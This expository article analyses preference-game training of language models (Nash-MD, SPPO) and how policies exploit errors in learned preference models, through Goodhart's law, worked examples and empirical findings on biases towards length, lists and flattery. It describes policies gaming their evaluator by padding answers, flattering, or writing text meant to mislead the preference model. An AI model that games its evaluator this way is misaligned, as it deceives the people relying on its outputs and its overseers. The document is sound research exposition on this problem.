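# How learned preference models are exploited when they serve as the payoff of a training game

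## Preference models, preference games and Goodhart's law

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it to give answers people like. To learn what people like, they usually ask a person to read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. People can't mark every response produced during training, so developers fit a second model to these comparisons and use it to evaluate the rest. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

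One family of methods trains a language model through a game in which two versions of the model answer the same prompt. Each version's payoff is the probability, according to the learned preference model, that its answer is the better one. Training raises this payoff, but the preference model gets some comparisons wrong, and an answer that wins only because of such a mistake is rewarded as much as one that people would choose.

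### From human choices to a preference model

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$, $y'$ for two responses. The true preference $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A preference model $\hat P$ is a learned function that takes the same three texts and returns an estimate of that probability. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest starting from a language model that already answers the question "which of these two do you prefer?" and refining it on human choices. The refinement is ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded choice, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training raises

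$$\log \hat P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

If 70 people in 100 choose $y$ over $y'$, the average of this quantity is highest when the model outputs 0.7.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best fit is therefore the true preference. This holds only for prompts and responses that the data-collecting policies can produce. Other responses are uncovered: the training loss contains no term for them, so the model's output depends on how the network generalises. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with finite data, the quality of the estimate depends on how many comparisons lie nearby.

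They also assume antisymmetry, meaning that the preference for $y$ over $y'$ and the preference for $y'$ over $y$ sum to one. A network that takes two responses as input in a fixed order may not have this property unless its designers build it in.

Most RLHF systems use a more restrictive model. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each response its own score $r(x, y)$ and derives the preference from the difference:

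$$\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives an 88% chance. The learned function $r$ is called a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, implicitly makes the same assumption.

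Scores are convenient because the differences between them add up. If $y$ scores one point more than $y'$ and $y'$ scores one point more than $y''$, then $y$ scores two points more than $y''$, and nobody has to compare $y$ with $y''$. For the same reason, scores can't represent cyclic preferences like those in an example from Munos and colleagues. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, and three equally common types of people. The first type always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each type is indifferent between the remaining pairs. Over the whole population, B beats A with probability $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12)/3 = 2/3$. By the same sum, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3.

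No set of scores reproduces this cycle, since it would need $r(B) > r(A) > r(C) > r(B)$. In log-odds, the three steps round the cycle add up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$, where the Bradley-Terry model requires zero. When the model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 17 percentage points each time. The cycle appears only in the average, since none of the three types has circular preferences. The example therefore doesn't depend on whether individuals ever hold such preferences, which psychologists have long disputed.

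### The preference game

If scores cannot order the responses, "the best response" may not exist, and training needs another target. Munos and colleagues take theirs from game theory. A policy $\pi$ is a language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. The preference between two policies is the average over prompts and over the responses they generate:

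$$\hat P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

In the preference game one player chooses $\pi$ and receives $\hat P(\pi \succ \pi')$; the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives the remainder, $1 - \hat P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The target of training is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^{\ast} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \hat P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

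The value of this game is 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can play the same policy, and antisymmetry then makes the result 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the two players' best guarantees add up to 1, and since the game is symmetric, each player has a policy that guarantees 1/2. Such a policy is an equilibrium policy, sometimes called the von Neumann winner.

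In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy chooses A, B and C with probability one third each, so any opponent wins half the time against it. But a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to a policy that always answers B. If one response beats every other in pairwise comparison (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that response.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than maximising a score does. If the first type of person is slightly rarer than the other two, response A has a tiny lead in score, and a score-maximising policy answers A every time. If the first type is slightly more common, that policy answers B every time. The equilibrium policy's three probabilities shift only a little between the two cases. This argument is fair when the preference data are faithful, but the equilibrium gives no protection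 when they are not, because $\hat P$, rather than people, decides which response wins. "No opponent beats $\pi^{\ast}$" means that no opponent beats it according to $\hat P$, and the minimum over $\pi'$ covers every policy, including policies whose responses resemble nothing in the preference data.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

For this reason among others, developers rarely play the game in its pure form. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Munos and colleagues give two motives: the preference model is more accurate on responses like those that produced its training data, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, one of several possible measures of distance between two probability distributions:

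$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Both players pay it. The first player's payoff becomes

$$\hat P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the regularisation strength. The opponent's penalty enters with a plus sign because one player's loss is the other's gain, so the game stays symmetric and its value stays at 1/2. Munos and colleagues prove that for $\beta > 0$ the game has exactly one equilibrium.

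Its form follows from a short calculation. Fix a prompt, and let the opponent play the equilibrium policy $\pi^{\ast}$. The best reply maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat P(y \succ \pi^{\ast}) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

over all $\pi$ whose probabilities sum to one. (The opponent's own penalty is a constant here and drops out.) Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

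$$\hat P(y \succ \pi^{\ast}) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

At equilibrium the best reply to $\pi^{\ast}$ is $\pi^{\ast}$ itself. Solving for it yields

$$\pi^{\ast}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat P(y \succ \pi^{\ast})}{\beta}\right).$$

The equilibrium policy multiplies the reference policy's weight on each response by the exponential of that response's expected payoff divided by $\beta$. Ordinary RLHF with a reward model has a solution of the same form, with the score $r(x,y)$ in place of the expected payoff. In the game, however, $\pi^{\ast}$ appears on both sides of the equation, because each response's expected payoff depends on how well it does against responses drawn from $\pi^{\ast}$ itself. This is why $\pi^{\ast}$ is called a fixed point.

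An example with two responses shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 1/2, and the preference model gives the first a 0.8 probability of being preferred to the second. Whatever mixture the opponent plays, the first response has a payoff 0.3 higher than the second, so at equilibrium it is $e^{0.3/\beta}$ times as likely. It gets 57% of the probability with $\beta = 1$ and 95% with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ decreases, the equilibrium depends more on the payoff and less on the reference policy. The payoff here is the preference probability itself, but some methods first apply another function to it, such as the log-odds.

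### How self-play approaches the equilibrium

Nobody can solve the fixed-point equation directly for a language model, because the sum over all possible responses has far too many terms. Training instead approaches the solution in rounds, and in each round the policy plays against itself or a closely related policy.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) is the simpler of two well-known schemes. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classical rule for solving games, the multiplicative-weights update:

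$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses that beat the current policy on average gain weight. One round in their experiments runs as follows.

1. The current policy writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the five with one another, and the average of a response's results estimates its win rate against the current policy.
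3. The procedure keeps the responses with the highest and the lowest PairRM score for each prompt.
4. Fine-tuning fits the change in each kept response's log-probability to the target $\eta\,(\text{win rate} - \tfrac12)$ with a squared loss. A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half the time becomes less likely.

Training consists of three such rounds, each with fresh prompts. PairRM is the only source of judgements throughout. Wu and colleagues also chose the training settings using win rates judged by PairRM on held-out prompts.

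The average of the policies over $T$ rounds provably approaches an equilibrium of the unregularised game, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, if each fit is exact and $\eta$ shrinks at the same rate. The experiments used three rounds, $\eta = 1000$ and the last policy instead of the average, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the method. The size of each update depends directly on how far the estimated win rate is from one half. *S-SPPO* (2026) calls this margin uncalibrated and rescales it by how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

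SPPO also has no fixed anchor to pull the policy back to where it began. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classes it as the special case of Nash learning in which the policy is its own reference. As a result, after $T$ exact rounds the weight of a response is its starting weight times $\exp(\eta \sum_t \hat P(y \succ \pi_t))$, so the payoffs add up in the exponent.

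Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, does pull it back. Each round first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1-\eta\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\eta\beta},$$

and then applies the exponential update to the mixture, with the mixture as opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\hat P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\big).$$

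Taking logarithms and setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ gives the fixed point of the regularised game again, except that the opponent is the mixture, a difference that vanishes as the step size $\eta$ goes to zero. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy itself converges, so there is no need to store and average the earlier ones. After $T$ rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. It applies to tabular policies, which, unlike language models, hold a separate number for every response.

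The version for language models uses gradient updates. The current policy writes one response, the mixture writes the other, and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of the first in proportion to $\hat P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12$ minus the penalty term. In a summarisation experiment, the weight of the reference in the mixture ranged from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (play against the fixed reference). Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 did best. The policy trained at 0.125 beat the self-play policy 59% of the time and the policy trained against the fixed reference 84% of the time. A language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged these comparisons, without human readers.

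The term "self-play" can be confusing because it refers to two kinds of method. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that use a preference model, such as SPPO, from methods such as SPIN, which treat a ground-truth response as the winner and the policy's own response as the loser. The second group imitates demonstrations and has no learned preference model whose errors a policy could exploit.

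### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now paraphrase the remark as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a preference game, the measure that becomes a target is the learned win rate.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers, and each has a counterpart in preference training.

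| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | In a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection for a high measure also selects for the noise in it | The response with the highest learned win rate among many owes part of its lead to random error in the model |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relation no longer holds | Training arrives at uncovered responses, such as answers far longer than any in the data |
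| Causal | Someone acts on a feature that accompanies the goal without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so padding raises the learned win rate and adds no information |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals acts on the measure | A capable policy deliberately writes text that misleads the preference model |

The variants of Goodhart's law differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that a measure equals the goal plus independent noise, and that the goal and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting harder for the measure then always improves the goal on average, but by less than the measure rises. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, each point gained on the measure brings an average of 0.8 points of the goal.

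*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds that normally distributed errors give only this weak effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. Whether hard optimisation wastes effort or does damage therefore depends on how often very large errors occur, which average accuracy does not measure.

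Extremal failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can estimate random error from held-out comparisons drawn from the same source as the training data, but those comparisons contain no information about responses that no policy has yet written.

The label "adversarial" can mislead in a preference game, because the players are adversaries of each other and the same preference model rewards both. Neither player has to intend to exploit the model's errors, since training can do so just by giving more weight to responses that benefit from them. Manheim and Garrabrant's "non-causal cobra effect" is a closer match. In this subcategory, a regulator rewards an agent on the regulator's own metric, and the agent's search then produces an extremal failure.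 The name comes from the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

### Preference hacking as two curves

Tracking two win rates of the current policy against the reference policy throughout training makes the failure measurable. The learned win rate, $\hat P(\pi_t \succ \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the preference model's estimate. The true win rate, $P(\pi_t \succ \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is how often people would prefer the current policy's responses. Preference hacking is a stretch of training in which the learned win rate rises while the true win rate stays flat or falls.

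Suppose the learned win rate climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.85, while the true win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.52. The policy improves at first, though by less than the learned win rate suggests. It hacks the preference model only once the true win rate starts to fall while the learned one keeps rising. Both win rates must be measured against the same fixed opponent, because in self-play a policy's win rate against itself is always 0.50, however good it is.

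The learned curve takes almost no effort to plot, but the true curve needs fresh human comparisons at many points in training, so researchers nearly always replace it with something easier to obtain. The best-known demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), did so deliberately, and for reward models. It used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human population. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

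In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(a - b \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and the coefficients $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Since normally distributed noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, they attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure. They did not expect adversarial failure from models as weak as theirs and warned that the formulas might not hold where it occurs. The gold model is also a stand-in, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

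The SPPO experiments showed a similar pattern in preference training itself. Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with an iterated form of IPO, which also optimises preference probabilities but fits its loss to pairs of responses. By the scores of PairRM, which had supplied the training signal, each round of IPO improved on the one before, and the third round of IPO beat the third round of SPPO. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4-Turbo compares responses with a fixed set of its own, IPO's length-adjusted win rate fell over the three rounds from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while SPPO's rose from 24.8% to 28.5%. IPO's average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters, and Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a bias in PairRM towards long answers.

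That explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on the adjustment for length. Without it, IPO's win rate went from 20.8% to 23.4% and then 22.5%, a small net gain. GPT-4-Turbo itself tends to favor long answers, and no people judged these responses.

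## How errors in the payoff change the solution of the game

An equilibrium policy computed from a flawed preference model can still be good. The largest error the model makes on any pair of responses limits how bad the policy can be. The argument for this limit leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the payoff alone decides the outcome.

### A guarantee from the worst error

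Fix one prompt, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the learned and the true preference:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{y,\,y'} \big|\hat P(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big|.$$

Suppose $\hat P$ is antisymmetric, and let $\hat\pi$ be an equilibrium policy of the game that $\hat P$ defines. Then, against every opponent $\pi'$,

$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \varepsilon.$$

The proof starts from antisymmetry, which makes the value of the learned game 1/2, so $\hat P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') \ge 1/2$ for every opponent policy $\pi'$. A win rate between two policies is a weighted average over pairs of responses. If the learned preference is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, the win rate is also off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true win rate of $\hat\pi$ is at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$ against any opponent.

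In games generally, the same reasoning gives an error bound twice as large. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that a Nash equilibrium of an estimated game is a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategy. One $\varepsilon$ accounts for error in the payoff for switching, and the other for error in the payoff for staying. In a preference game, the payoff for staying contains no error because every policy wins exactly half the time against itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives this lemma from antisymmetry. A preference model that favours whichever response comes first breaks antisymmetry, and the guarantee falls to $1/2 - 2\varepsilon$.

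Training usually stops before it reaches the equilibrium. If the best opponent beats the trained policy with a learned win rate of $1/2 + \gamma$, the policy's guaranteed true win rate is $1/2 - \varepsilon - \gamma$. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves the general result that a player can gain at most $2\varepsilon + \gamma$ by switching strategies.

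The guarantee is cautious because it treats every pair as if it had the worst error. The exact relation is

$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') = \hat P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') - \sum_{y,\,y'} \hat\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\big[\hat P(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Only responses that $\hat\pi$ gives enter the sum as $y$, and only overrating them lowers the true win rate. Errors about other responses do not directly lower it, but they affect which responses the policy gives. With many prompts, each prompt has its own $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee uses their average.

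### Why test accuracy does not supply ε

Developers usually report a preference model's accuracy. Munos and colleagues define it as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the summary the human rater chose a probability of at least 1/2. Their 3-billion-parameter preference model peaked at about 78%, and a reward model of the same size at about 76%. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of the best reward models of the time at 70–80%.

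If 78% of people prefer one summary over the other in each pair, a perfect model outputs exactly 0.78 for the preferred summary, so it has $\varepsilon = 0$ but an accuracy of only 0.78.

A preference model with high accuracy can also lead to a very bad policy. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the model ranks every pair correctly except that it prefers the worst response to each of the other 999. It is wrong on 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, but the equilibrium policy gives the worst response every time. These errors barely lower the model's accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, and they don't lower it at all if the policies that produced the data never write that response.

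The guarantee requires every estimated payoff to be within the same margin of error at once, which *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) calls a uniform approximation. Sampling can achieve this only in small games. For the 1,000 responses above, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires about 3,400 human choices on each pair to bring every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. That comes to 1.7 billion choices for a single prompt, while Munos and colleagues trained on 92,820 examples in total. A neural network generalises to the remaining pairs, but its average error does not limit its error on a particular pair. Ye and colleagues prove guarantees that depend on which comparisons the data cover instead of on the error for the worst pair.

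Developers can at least discover that $\varepsilon$ is large, because if learned and true win rates differ by some amount on average, they differ by at least that much for some pair. In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the self-play policy beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF 74% of the time under the preference model used in training, but 49% of the time under PaLM 2 Large. If PaLM 2's judgements matched people's, $\varepsilon$ would be around 0.25 or more. Part of the gap may come from the KL penalty, which the first figure includes and the second doesn't. Self-play beat the reference policy 98% of the time under both models, so testing only against that policy would have shown no disagreement.

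### A false winner and a false cycle

Two small examples show how an error changes the equilibrium. Suppose there are three responses, and 90% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_1$ to $y_3$, and $y_2$ to $y_3$. Then $y_1$ is the Condorcet winner and $y_3$ is the worst response. The table compares the true preferences with two flawed models.

| | True preference | Model with a false winner | Model with a false cycle |
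|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Equilibrium policy | always $y_1$ | always $y_3$ | one third each |
| Largest error $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Guaranteed true win rate | 0.50 | 0.09 | none |
| Actual true win rate against $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The false-winner model gives $y_3$ a 51% chance of beating each of the other two answers. A policy that puts total probability $m$ on $y_1$ and $y_2$ has a learned win rate of $0.5 - 0.01m$ against $y_3$. An equilibrium policy must have a learned win rate of at least 0.5 against every opponent, so $m$ must be zero and the policy always answers $y_3$, even though people prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ nine times out of ten.

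The equilibrium would be the same if the model gave $y_3$ a 99% chance instead of 51%. At 49%, the model's largest error would shrink only from 0.41 to 0.39, but the equilibrium policy would always answer $y_1$, the response people like best.

The size of the false lead does affect how training gets there. Suppose training starts from a policy that gives each response one third of the time and applies the multiplicative-weights update in small steps. At first $y_1$ gains because it beats $y_2$ by a wide margin, and the policy's true win rate against the starting policy rises to about 57%. Once $y_2$ has almost vanished, only the one-point lead of $y_3$ over $y_1$ drives the updates. Over a much longer period, $y_3$ takes over and the true win rate falls to 23%. The learned win rate against the starting policy peaks at 58%, soon after the true one, and ends at 51%. It can fall because each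 update responds to the current opponent, not to the starting policy.

The false-cycle model reverses a single pair by giving $y_3$ a 90% chance of beating $y_1$. Each response now beats one of the others and loses to the third at the same rate, so the equilibrium policy gives all three equally often. Its true win rate against $y_1$ is $(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.23$. The general guarantee is useless here because $1/2 - 0.8$ is negative, but the exact relation gives the right figure. The policy answers $y_3$ a third of the time and the model overrates $y_3$ against $y_1$ by 0.8, so the win rate is $0.5 - 0.8/3 \approx 0.23$.

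A much slighter reversal does nearly as much damage. Let $y_1$ lead $y_2$ by a margin $a$ above one half, $y_2$ lead $y_3$ by $b$, and $y_3$ lead $y_1$ by $c$. Every response breaks even against the equilibrium policy when

$$\hat\pi(y_1) : \hat\pi(y_2) : \hat\pi(y_3) = b : c : a.$$

If the model predicts that $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 51% of the time, the margins are $a = b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.01$. The policy then answers $y_1$ 49% of the time, $y_3$ 49% and $y_2$ 1%. Although the error is half as large, the worst response, $y_3$, gets more probability than before. The policy's true win rate against $y_1$ is 0.30.

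Comparing win rates before and after training can miss this kind of harm. Suppose the starting policy answers $y_1$ 80% of the time and each of the other two answers 10% of the time. Against that policy, the false-cycle equilibrium has a learned win rate of exactly 0.50 and a true win rate of 0.31. People are worse off, but this doesn't count as preference hacking because the learned win rate hasn't risen.

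Learned models do produce cycles. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) applied PairRM to summaries written by language models and found that 1.4% of triples were cyclic. It is unclear from this count how many of these cycles also occur in people's preferences.

### Large errors that do no harm

In both examples, the damage comes from comparisons where the model gets the majority preference backwards. Larger errors can leave the solution unchanged if they don't reverse any majority. Suppose 99% of people prefer $y_1$ to each of the other two responses and the model outputs 51%. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.48 and the guarantee is a true win rate of only 0.02, but the equilibrium policy still always answers $y_1$.

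Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, treat a learned preference model as a distorted version of the true preference. Their theorem on which payoff functions preserve a Condorcet winner implies that the winner remains the only equilibrium if the model gets every pairwise majority right. If the model is antisymmetric, getting the winner's comparisons right is enough, because mistakes about the order of the other responses don't affect the equilibrium.

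Shi and colleagues conclude that training through a game is highly robust, but their condition is demanding. The model must put the winner ahead of every other possible response, including responses that rarely appear in the data, and it must get close majorities right. They assume that no pair is exactly tied and point out that an odd number of raters ensures this, but the resulting majority may still be due to chance. It takes 10,000 independent choices for a 51% majority to be two standard errors above one half.

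Ahmed and colleagues call this weakness the fragile consensus problem. They generated 60 games in which three responses form a cycle with one slim majority, between 51.5% and 54%, and two solid ones, between 75% and 90%. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with a slim majority of 53% and both solid majorities are 83%, then by the formula above the unregularised equilibrium policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 48% of the time each. But if $y_1$'s true share against $y_2$ is 47%, then $y_2$ beats both of the other responses, and the correct policy always gives $y_2$.

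The policy is very different but loses little, since its true win rate against $y_2$ is still 47%. The guarantee limits the loss from an error of 0.06 to six percentage points. The false winner does serious harm because the model is wrong by 41 points, even though it gives $y_3$ only a tiny lead. An error that moves a predicted preference just past one half can therefore decide which answer the policy gives, but the harm to people depends on how strongly they prefer another answer.

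The measured losses in these games were small too. Ahmed and colleagues let an adversary choose the opponent and alter the preferences within a fixed budget. Reducing the slim majority to a tie took less than 2% of the budget. The equilibrium policy of the unaltered game was computed with a light KL penalty. Its worst-case value was about 0.032 below the best achievable, or roughly three percentage points of win rate.

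*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) calls an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium in every slightly altered game. A Condorcet winner remains an equilibrium as long as the errors are smaller than its narrowest margin over 50%, so a response that beats every other at least 60% of the time can tolerate any error below 0.1. A policy that mixes several responses is generally not robust, because its probabilities depend on the exact margins.

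### What the opponent contributes

The opponent is the reason for using a game at all. A policy that always gives the same answer may have a weakness, and an opponent that finds the weakness forces the policy to change. But the opponent looks for weaknesses with the learned model, so it also finds answers that the model overrates. When it considers a response $y$ against the current policy $\pi$, the learned payoff splits into two parts:

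$$\hat P(y \succ \pi) \;=\; \underbrace{P(y \succ \pi)}_{\text{real weakness of } \pi} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat P(y \succ \pi) - P(y \succ \pi)}_{\text{overrating of } y}.$$

The opponent looks for the response with the highest learned win rate, which is the sum of the true win rate and the model's error, and it cannot separate the two. If 1,000 candidate responses each have a true win rate of 50% against the current policy, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the candidate with the highest learned win rate appears to win about 66% of the time. With a million candidates, the figure is about 74%. In both cases, training changes the policy as if it had a weakness, although none of the candidates is actually better.

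In self-play the policy is its own opponent, so whatever the search finds soon becomes part of the policy's answers. In the false cycle, the payoff wrongly has $y_3$ beating $y_1$, so the equilibrium policy plays other answers two thirds of the time to limit its losses to $y_3$.

A fixed opponent performs neither task. Against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often, the false-winner model gives $y_1$ a payoff of 63% and $y_3$ a payoff of 51%, so training would end with $y_1$, the right answer. This result is partly luck. A fixed opponent can't expose weaknesses that appear only against other responses, and the policy can still find answers that the model overrates against that opponent.

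Munos and colleagues suggested that "preference hacking" might explain why the policy they trained only against the fixed reference performed badly against nearly all the others. Their figures give this explanation little support. The policy beat the reference 93% of the time under the preference model used in training (with the KL penalty included) and 94% of the time according to PaLM 2. Against the RLHF policy, it won 17% and 15% of the time. If the policy had exploited the preference model, its win rates under that model should have been well above those from PaLM 2, but they were nearly the same. It seems more likely that the policy learned too little from a weak opponent.

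### The examples as cases of Goodhart's law

The false winner fits the extremal variant best, because random error in well-sampled comparisons is very unlikely to produce it. A response that truly wins 10% of its comparisons would win six or more in a sample of ten only about once in 7,000 samples, and here the model is wrong about two pairs. If a response hardly appears in the data, there are too few comparisons to correct such an error. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In "model insufficiency", the learned relation is a simplification that works only in the observed region. In a "change in regime", the relation itself is different elsewhere. An example of model insufficiency is a model that learned from short summaries that longer is better and then applies the rule to answers of several pages.

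The same false winner can also be a causal failure. If $y_3$ is $y_1$ with padding, the failure is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures in their experiments to look like regressional ones, so the shape of a curve may not identify the cause.

A false cycle as severe as the one in the table is probably extremal too, but the gap in the data can be harder to see because $y_1$ and $y_3$ may both be common in the preference data and still almost never be compared with each other. A developer who checks only whether each response resembles the training data would miss this gap.

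When sampling error reverses a slim majority, the result is a case of regressional Goodhart. The reversal changes the game's solution but does people little harm, so it is close to what *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless but not harmful. The false winner is an example of the strong, harmful form, because training lowers the policy's win rate against its own starting point from 50% to 23%.

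For regressional failures, *Embedded Agency* suggests a simple remedy, "just use Bayes", which in a preference model means moving each uncertain estimate towards one half. This helps less in an unregularised game than elsewhere, because lowering an estimate from 51% to, say, 50.2% leaves the majority on the same side, so a false winner still gets all of the probability.

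## Which errors of preference models are exploited in practice

The false winner and the false cycle are made-up examples. Real preference models and LLM judges make several known kinds of error, but it is harder to show that training exploits them. Comparing a model's choices on prepared pairs of responses with people's choices can reveal errors that a policy could exploit. Only a training run can show whether a policy does exploit them, by tracking how common the favoured feature becomes in its responses. Such runs are rarer than tests on prepared pairs, and most of them use a reward model instead of a preference game.

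### Length and list formatting

Annotators often choose a longer answer because it contains more, and a list because it is easy to read. A model fitted to their choices can learn to favour the length or the list itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model added one feature to each answer (length, a list, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and then rewrote the result without it, so both versions came from the same rewriter. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the versions, and three people also compared 100 pairs per feature.

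The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time, but lists were the smallest error because people preferred them about as often as the models did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. A policy that learns to write lists therefore mostly gives people what they prefer. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also picked the flattering version 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

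Across all five features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. This overstates what a policy could exploit, because where people are evenly split, any preference will differ from a three-person majority's about half the time, even if the model's predicted probability is exactly right. A more useful measure is the gap between how often the reward models preferred the altered version and how often people did, which averaged 20.5 percentage points.

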